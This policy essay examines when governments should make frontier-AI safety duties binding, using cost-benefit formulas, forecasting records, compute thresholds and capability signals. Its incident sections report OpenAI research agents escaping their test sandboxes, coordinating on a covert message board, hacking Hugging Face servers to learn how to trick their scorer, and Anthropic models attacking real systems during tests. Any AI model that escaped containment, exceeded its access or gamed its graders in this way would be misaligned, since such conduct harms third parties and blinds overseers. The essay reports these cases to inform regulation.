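| Duty to disclose information and report incidents | Serious harm is plausible, and companies have relevant information that the government lacks |
| Access for independent testers | Which abilities or failures to look for, and why the company's own tests may not be enough |
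| General duty to keep risks at an acceptable level | A credible route to harm, and enough about safeguards to judge whether a company's are adequate |
| Detailed technical rule | The required method reduces the harm, at every company the rule covers and for as long as it applies |

When officials do not understand a risk, they can be justified in requiring businesses to disclose information about it, because the purpose of disclosure is to improve that understanding. But ignorance alone is not enough, or officials could investigate any business they knew nothing about. They also need a plausible reason to expect serious harm, and they should ask only for information that someone will use.

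How precisely a risk must be understood also depends on the cost of the measure. Suppose experts can say only that an accident has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-10 chance of happening each year, and that it would cause between $10 billion and $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $10 billion a year. A reporting duty that costs $1 million a year and prevents a fifth of the loss is worthwhile even at the bottom of that range, where it saves $2 million. A technical rule that costs $500 million a year and prevents half the loss saves between $5 million and $5 billion, so nobody can tell whether it is worthwhile until researchers narrow the range.

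Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", to specific rules, such as a speed limit. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, because the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and safety practices are new. They also recommend that governments closely supervise how companies apply the principles and quickly build regulators' expertise. Requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges. Principles also leave companies, which employ many of the leading safety researchers, free to invent better safeguards.

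American nuclear regulation gives some support to Schuett and colleagues' argument. It began with detailed rules, but critics considered them too burdensome, and they did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s the NRC moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge an important difference, which is that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did. AI regulators know less than the industry, so they have even more reason to avoid writing detailed rules too early.

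Even if the law sets only a broad principle, such as requiring developers to keep risk at an acceptable level, a regulator still has to decide whether a developer has done so. Schuett and colleagues assume that judging a company's safeguards is easier than designing them. That is reasonable for a misuse filter, because independent experts can try to get past it, but much less so for loss of control if neither the company nor the regulator has a test it can trust. The regulator would then have to block the model without proof that it was dangerous, or approve it without proof that it was safe. The UK government acknowledged a related problem in 2024, when it doubted that available techniques could justify declaring any AI system safe.

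Principles are also harder to enforce, as Schuett and colleagues accept. A company accused of taking an unacceptable risk can argue about what "acceptable" means, and it will usually have more technical experts than the regulator. They also concede that companies' commercial incentives could be a reason to choose either approach. A company that wants to cut corners may interpret a principle in its own favor, or follow a detailed rule to the letter and ignore its purpose.

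Moving from principles to specific rules does not always require a government to know more about a risk. Officials could require developers to report within 72 hours any agent that escapes its testing environment, without knowing why agents escape. Schuett and colleagues allow for such cases, since they think governments can already specify what information developers should report. Officials could also set a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model without knowing exactly how harm would occur, but the limit could do much more harm than good if the danger turned out to be slight. So it helps to ask how specific a rule is, what assumption about the cause of harm it depends on, and what happens if that assumption is wrong.

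In biology, the evidence supports both requiring companies to test their models and share the results, and funding larger trials with current models. It does not yet support a rule that ties a particular benchmark score to a fixed set of safeguards, because Hong and colleagues found that high scores poorly predicted what beginners could do. A general duty to take precautions is easier to defend because the precautions can change when new trial results come in.

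The evidence on hacking can support stronger requirements. Tests of a model's ability to exploit software flaws are good enough for a government to require independent testing before release, provided testers replace benchmarks once models approach the maximum score. The government could also require developers to warn the makers of important software early enough for them to fix the flaws a new model finds. This duty would be useful even if rival models caught up within months.

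For loss of control, the strongest case is for reporting duties. A regulator could require developers to report escapes, attempted escapes, and how often a model shows signs of recognising a test. The regulator could then judge how much to trust a clean test result.

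## Weighing the cost of acting too early against acting too late

Officials who know enough about a risk to justify a measure still have to choose when to adopt it. Adopting it too early costs money and may prove to be a response to a false alarm, while adopting it too late leaves people exposed in the meantime. A short calculation helps compare the two errors, even though nobody can measure all of its terms precisely.

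### The break-even probability

Suppose a government is choosing between imposing a duty now and waiting. Let C be the cost of acting early, including what companies spend on compliance and what the public loses if useful products arrive later. Let L be the loss if the risk is real, and p the probability that it is. Acting later would still prevent some of the loss, so let r be the share of L that acting now would prevent and acting later would not. Acting now is worthwhile if

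p × r × L > C.

With the invented values C = $2 billion, L = $200 billion and r = 0.25, acting now saves an extra $50 billion if the risk is real. The duty therefore pays for itself if p is above 2/50, or 4 per cent. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The duty costs $10 billion | 20% |
| The duty costs $0.2 billion | 0.4% |
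| The loss would be $20 billion | 40% |
| Acting now prevents an extra 90% of the loss | 1.1% |
| Acting now prevents an extra 5% of the loss | 20% |
| Acting now prevents an extra 1% of the loss | 100% |

Nobody can give a sound probability for an attack with an AI-designed virus, but officials may be able to agree on whether it is above or below 4 per cent. The formula also helps to show where people disagree. Two people who both put p at 10 per cent will reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a delay would add 25 per cent of the loss and the other thinks 5 per cent.

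The formula is less useful when the possible loss is very large. If L is $100 trillion, the break-even probability in the example falls to 0.008 per cent, and almost any duty seems worthwhile. But nobody can reliably tell a probability that small from zero, and a duty that does nothing to prevent the catastrophe is worthless however large L is. Supporters of a duty should therefore have to explain how it would reduce the loss, not just how bad the loss would be.

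### What waiting can teach

A government can also wait and act only if evidence of danger appears. Suppose the duty would prevent 75 per cent of the $200 billion loss if adopted today, and 50 per cent if adopted in a year. Adopting it today is better than never adopting it if p is above 1.3 per cent. But if a year of research will show for certain whether the risk is real, a government that waits pays for the duty only if it needs it. Acting today is then better than waiting only if p is above 3.8 per cent. Between those two figures, adopting the duty today is better than never adopting it, but waiting is better still. Economists call this advantage of waiting option value.

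The advantage of waiting shrinks if the research is poor. If the research has only an even chance of detecting a real danger, and the government does nothing without evidence, acting today beats waiting once p is above about 2 per cent. A government that says it is waiting for evidence should therefore be able to say what research it expects and when the results are due.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. The speed at which people learn about this risk is central to the model. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose they start out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology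 would cause its disaster after five years on average. Five years without a disaster would lower their estimate to about 4 per cent, and ten years would lower it to about 1.5 per cent.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as the risk looks lower. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. If regulators cannot tailor rules to each sector, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

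If the possible damage is large, faster growth in the technology is eventually a reason to adopt it more slowly. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, yearly damage that starts at $1 billion and grows by 2 per cent a year has a present value of $33 billion. If it grows by 4 per cent, the present value is $100 billion. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, whereas an irreversible disaster does more damage every year.

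Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and several of their model's assumptions matter for frontier AI. The planner controls a single economy, so no rival country gains from a delay. The model covers the use of a technology across the economy, not its development or testing. It also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology.

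Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that last assumption. If harms come to light only through use, waiting teaches nothing. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 10 if the technology is harmful, and that society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. In Gans's model, full use for one period is certain to reveal any harm. If society can then withdraw the technology, adopting it at once is worthwhile if

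1 − 10p + 0.9 × (1 − p) > 0,

which means a probability of harm below about 17 per cent. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 10 per cent.

If society cannot withdraw the technology, immediate full adoption is best only when the probability of harm is below about 5.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, starting at half scale is best. Gans's case for speed is therefore weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one that a company can switch off. It is also weaker for rare catastrophes, since a period of wide use might not reveal them.

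Developers can learn a lot about a frontier AI model's hacking ability from tests, but may discover how agents built on it behave only when people give them real work. A duty to test models and report incidents helps with both kinds of learning, so waiting for more evidence is a poor reason to delay it. It is a better reason to delay expensive restrictions whose design depends on the test results.

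### Harm and rules that are hard to undo

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the early motor car, when a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

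Because people are bad at foreseeing harm, Collingridge recommended choices whose errors soon become apparent and are easy to correct. How far the dilemma applies to AI depends on how a company releases a model. Even years after release, the company can add a misuse filter within hours to a model on its own servers, but it can do nothing about copies of the weights on other people's computers.

When harm may be irreversible, the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less caution today, as the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich explained in a 2003 paper on the precautionary principle. A society that expects to know more later has a reason to avoid steps it cannot undo. But better knowledge will also help it protect itself later, which makes some exposure today more tolerable. In one standard model, the prospect of learning justifies less exposure today only if people's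 relative risk aversion, a measure of their dislike of gambles with their wealth, is below 1. Many economists assume it is higher. These models also need probabilities for the possible outcomes, which experts on loss of control do not have.

Precaution can be irreversible too, because companies cannot recover what they have spent on compliance and rules often stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Suppose a duty costs $0.5 billion to introduce and $0.5 billion a year to run. If the legislature repeals it after three years because the danger turned out not to exist, the total cost is $2 billion, as in the original example. If the duty lasts 20 years, it costs $10.5 billion and the break-even probability rises from 4 to 21 per cent.

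An expiry date can make early action easier to justify. The law has to last long enough for companies to comply and for evidence to accumulate, or companies may wait for it to lapse. A compulsory review is safer than an expiry date where the danger could still be growing when the law would expire.

### Lead time and the record of forecasters

Laws take time to have an effect. Suppose a new duty takes 18 months to come into force. A government that acts today gets protection from month 18, and one that waits a year gets it from month 30. Acting today therefore makes a difference only to harm between months 18 and 30, so its value depends on how capable models will be then.

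Assume the risk is real, the duty would completely prevent the harm once in force, and the harm has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in the next 12 months but a 25 per cent chance between months 18 and 30. An official who looks only at the coming year would use r = 0.05 and conclude that acting now requires p to be above 20 per cent. The correct r is 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 4 per cent.

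Officials therefore need forecasts, and recent ones have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. A legislature that had timed a rule by this forecast would have been at least a year late.

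Other forecasts missed by more. Todd expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it scored 53 per cent a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

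The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Company leaders have an interest in impressing investors, but a regulator who dismissed all their predictions as hype would have done worse than one who allowed for some delay.

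Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, made many specific predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They revised the figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

This record covers only 18 months, and many of the misses have the same cause. Todd was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new. Now that forecasters have adjusted, they could err next in the other direction. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet greatly affect employment or economic output. Benchmark scores can rise much faster than the ability to do harm, as the laboratory trial with beginners suggested. A government planning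 a duty could test it against both a slow and a fast forecast, and prioritize measures that would be worthwhile under either.

### Compute thresholds and the danger of measuring the wrong thing

Early rules tend to rely on whatever is easy to measure. For frontier AI, lawmakers have often chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the European AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold ten times higher.

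According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), no research had found that models above the threshold in California's vetoed bill were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. But in the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by computing for longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold.

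Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every major frontier AI law or draft depended on the assumption that progress comes mainly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Caputo thought this stage might be reaching its limits. Todd's later review found that pretraining has continued to produce gains, alongside reinforcement learning, longer computation during use, and software that lets models act as agents. Training compute therefore still matters, but it does not measure the last two.

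The total computing used to train a model is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If states answer differently, a model could be covered in one and exempt in another. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept their models below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit their calculations.

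If a threshold misses half of the dangerous models, acting early prevents about half as much harm. In the original example, r falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the break-even probability doubles to 8 per cent. A threshold can also cover models that are not dangerous, which adds to the cost of acting early. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Rules meant for the largest companies could then protect those companies from new competitors.

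These faults are a better reason to make thresholds easy to change than to have no rule. The European threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate models below it and must update the criteria as the technology changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, which would spare small firms. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold for frontier models with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

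### Benefits that never arrive

Early rules, or even the prospect of them, can also delay useful inventions. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that found patenting on implants fell 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of what patients lost, but people who would have benefited from a delayed treatment rarely know it.

The Hoover Institution, an American think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that precaution has caused deaths and diverted money from larger and better-known dangers. One of its examples is a late-1980s campaign against chlorine compounds, including the chlorine used to disinfect drinking water. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It describes the costs of prevention as tangible, short-term and easy to assign, and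 the costs of inaction as vague, widely spread and usually longer-term.

They describe different costs. A company can show a minister how much it spends on compliance, but nobody can produce a similar figure for a medicine that a slower model failed to discover, or for a disease that will appear in 30 years. An official who counts only visible costs may therefore act too early or too late. For frontier AI, a duty that stops a release loses far more benefits than one that requires a report, so C has to be estimated separately for each measure.

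### Four false alarms out of 88

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested the common criticism that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they gathered cases that critics and others had described as overreactions. Only 4 of the 88 cases were false alarms by the standard in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's later account of the results for the European Environment Agency. A case met that standard only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected danger was absent.

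| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four included a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and America's long reluctance to allow irradiated food. In a third case, officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had in 1970. The most expensive was the 1976 American vaccination programme against swine flu.

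That programme began after a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers and killed one. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a link with a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came. Acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable given what is known at the time. The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, $135 million was worth spending as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. Lawsuits and state spending took the cost above $200 million, which raises that threshold to just over 10 per cent, before counting the people the vaccine harmed.

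One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have kept the option of mass vaccination open at a lower cost. Officials rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long, and in 1957 an epidemic had spread faster than the vaccine. But they never discussed the idea openly at the meeting that recommended mass vaccination. When the programme collapsed, the press accused the government of incompetence. An AI regulator that restricted a model over a danger that turned out not to exist might face the same criticism and find it harder to act next time, though there is little evidence on how long such damage lasts.

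The 88 cases came from books, articles and interviews rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so 4 in 88 is not a rate of false alarms. It mainly shows whether the critics chose good examples. The verdicts also depend on the burden of proof. In 32 cases, a government had acted and the researchers thought the evidence clear, and 4 of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. Another 32 cases are disputed. If half of them proved harmless, the share would rise to 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. Some of those disputes may never end, because a successful ban removes the exposure that researchers would need to study.

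Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers labelled many uncertain risks as real without proof of actual or potential harm, for example by treating disputed statistical associations as established causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. Even if a risk was real, a particular rule may not have been worth its cost.

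Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, partly because governments can quickly correct them. Two of their own cases suggest that correction can be slow. The American food regulator withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Congress did not remove the 1977 saccharin warning until 2000. The study gives good reason to doubt lists of supposed overreactions, but little reason to assume that governments would repeal a mistaken AI rule soon after the evidence changed.

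### What a late start costs

Long delays over real dangers are easy to find. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. The agency's collection of such cases has the opposite bias to a list of overreactions, because its editors chose hazards that turned out to be real. But the asbestos case does show how large r can be when a disease takes decades to appear, since the ban did not help people who had already breathed the fibres.

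Delay also gives people time to become dependent on a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might find it impossible to stop using chatbots even if it became clear that they harmed learning. AI capabilities spread as they become cheaper, and Ball expected an expensive one to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. A regulator that could have supervised five companies may then have to deal with hundreds of users and developers, some of them abroad.

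A disaster can prompt lawmakers to act, but the law they pass may be a poor one. After several dog attacks in 1991, the British government rushed the Dangerous Dogs Act through Parliament. The act banned certain types of dog, which the authorities had to identify largely by appearance. If the owner of a banned dog broke the rules, courts had to order the dog destroyed, even if it had never hurt anyone. Parliament gave courts more discretion in 1997.

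Some laws passed after disasters, such as prompt corrective action for banks, work much better than others. Economists had proposed a similar system several years earlier, so lawmakers could start from a detailed design.

Governments can prepare for AI similarly. While the evidence is still weak, they can draft emergency powers, consult companies on them, and train the staff who would use them. The draft may address the wrong danger, but preparing it is far less of a burden than a binding duty. If preparation cuts the time between a decision and its effect from 18 months to six, a government can wait a year to decide and still have protection as early as one that starts the ordinary process today.

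## Which signals should trigger the shift for frontier AI

To decide when to use their powers over frontier AI, officials can look at what models can do, at incidents, at how individual companies behave, and at whether companies across the industry are keeping to voluntary practices. For each signal, they can ask what it shows, how early it comes, who holds the information, and how a company could game it. The answers help them decide whether the signal supports making a duty binding, enforcing a duty against one company, or both.

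| Signal | What it shows | How early it comes | Who holds the information | How to game it | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability observed in tests | A model can do something dangerous | Often before harm, but after the research that produced the ability | Mostly the developer | Use weak tests or a convenient baseline | Making a duty binding |
| Ability expected soon | The developer forecasts a danger | Earliest | Almost only the developer | Shade the forecast up or down | Making a duty binding |
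| Incident or near miss | A safeguard failed in practice | After a failure, but often before a disaster | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Avoid looking, or define incidents narrowly | Both |
| Broken promise or misleading report | Officials cannot rely on what this developer tells them | Varies | Staff and outside reviewers | Promise little, or redact a lot | Mainly enforcement |
| Openly weakened promise | The developer finds the promise too costly | Often before harm | The public | Blame rivals | Making a duty binding |
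| Careful companies losing ground | Voluntary practice may not last | Slow to become clear | Many companies, each with a part | Exaggerate the pressure | Making a duty binding |

### Ability observed and ability expected

A crossed capability threshold is mainly a reason to make safeguards compulsory for every developer that reaches it. It is a reason for enforcement only if a developer then omits a safeguard the law already requires, because building a model with a dangerous ability does not normally breach any duty.

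A threshold can depend on what testers have observed or on what the developer expects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for both in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, an ability that could bring on every other dangerous ability sooner. The company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if better hardware and methods would normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

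In an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and had not concluded that any current model met the threshold. A technical report dated the day before said that Anthropic's newest model did not, though it called the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the prospectus. The October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later the company added that this had already happened.

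An acceleration in AI progress is hard to notice in time. Suppose an index of AI ability normally rises by one point a month, and any one model can land three points above or below the trend by chance. If the pace doubles, a model released three months later will be only three points above the old trend, which could be chance. After a year at the faster pace, the gap is 12 points and hard to dismiss, but by then the developer has made two years' worth of progress. The delay is even longer because the research behind a model takes place months before anyone can test it.

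A trigger based on expectation can take effect earlier, but it gives outsiders much less to check. Zinner notes that the prospectus does not identify the future models, quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date. The company's motives are also hard to judge, because claiming that research is accelerating may attract investors, while hiding a known risk from them risks a lawsuit.

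Governments could require developers to file dated forecasts on a named measure, so that their expectations are easier to check. A regulator could compare each forecast with what happened and give less weight to forecasts from a company that kept guessing low. This would take a year or two to become useful, and a developer could still choose a measure that made it look good.

### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

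Five days before Anthropic's statement, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

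The main measurement, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that the acceleration is smaller than it appears in Anthropic's own data, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

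This evidence cannot settle whether progress had passed a threshold of exactly 2. Reading the confidence interval as a rough probability gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. A rule requiring a decision only when the best estimate reached 2 would not have been triggered, but one requiring a decision once the chance exceeded 25 per cent would have been. The second rule makes more sense where a missed alarm would do much more harm than a false one, because it keeps officials from treating an uncertain result as reassurance.

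In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November evidence differently from Anthropic's earlier reports and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

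If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, its statement came almost four months later. At twice the old pace, the company would have made almost eight months' worth of progress in that time.

Outsiders cannot resolve the question because they have not seen most of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing the details could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect, but the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

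A regulator with a legal right to read the full version could check that judgement without publishing the details. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the regulator would not find a simple answer. Measurement may also get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR study of public models, concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming more difficult to measure.

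Whether a company declares that it has reached a threshold depends partly on the consequences of doing so. Under Anthropic's older policy, a declaration could have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to make one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this among Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy. The consequences are now milder. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

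Attaching a heavy duty to a company's own declaration would recreate the old incentive. A government could instead let the declaration trigger a review and base the heavier duty on what independent testers find.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Incidents give officials evidence about safeguards as well as AI models' abilities. The most serious one in the summer of 2026 began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models in test environments that were supposed to keep AI agents apart and, in many cases, off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents bypassed both restrictions and used an internal software package service as a message board.

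OpenAI's staff saw parts of this weeks before the attack. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who later led the security response did not know about the board or understand what the team had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

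Over the next few days agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into some of OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The following day OpenAI, unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

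OpenAI found several causes. The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. The company had let the agents reason for an unusually long time and given them weaker safeguards than it uses in public products. Earlier training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended.

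METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject their answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says its scorer did not make the check they expected, so this effort did not improve their scores.

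OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It isolated the main model involved, delayed the release of another and tightened its monitoring. It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by late August, and California sued it in November.

### Three breaches that Anthropic had missed

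OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents.

The cause at Anthropic was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection live. The models then treated real companies as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

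The models reacted differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped. Anthropic sees this as grounds for cautious optimism but acknowledges that three incidents are not an experiment.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, suspended its hacking tests the same day and found all three incidents by the next day. It informed the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without the review, the breaches might have remained unknown, because they occurred in only about one run in 23,500.

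### What incidents can justify

In these cases, an enforcer would care most about what each company knew. OpenAI had already had near misses in May and June. If a duty to contain agents had applied, continuing the tests after those warnings would have been a much stronger reason for a penalty than failing to foresee the first escape. Anthropic found its breaches late because nobody had looked carefully enough, but it acted quickly once it looked.

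A rule-maker would care more about whether other companies have the same weaknesses, and the evidence now suggests that they do. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. This supports requiring every developer to isolate and monitor its test environments.

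The differences between the cases should influence what the duty requires. At OpenAI, agents exploited unknown software flaws to escape, while Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake. A rule that only required developers to check their internet settings would have prevented the breaches at Anthropic but not the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to monitor agents during tests, and to stop a test when an agent reaches a real system, would have helped in both cases.

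A company can keep its incident count low most easily by not looking for incidents. A rival of Anthropic that had reviewed none of its test runs would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer. Officials should compare the number of incidents a company reports with how much it checked, and treat a failure to check as a warning sign. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A law requiring this could list the events that must be investigated, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems, so that the company does not decide which events count as serious.

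### Breaking a promise and revising it

A developer's conduct can show whether officials can rely on its promises and reports, but it is hard to tell whether developers have kept their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House two years earlier, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was just over half the available marks overall, and 17 per cent on protecting model weights. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored badly, so a low score shows that outsiders cannot verify the promise, but not whether the company broke it.

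Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a clearer case because its text changed in public. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model past a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with version 3.0. Williams and Freund compare the two.

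| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied commitment to pause development and deployment | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Part of Anthropic's own future commitments | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In force | Still in force |
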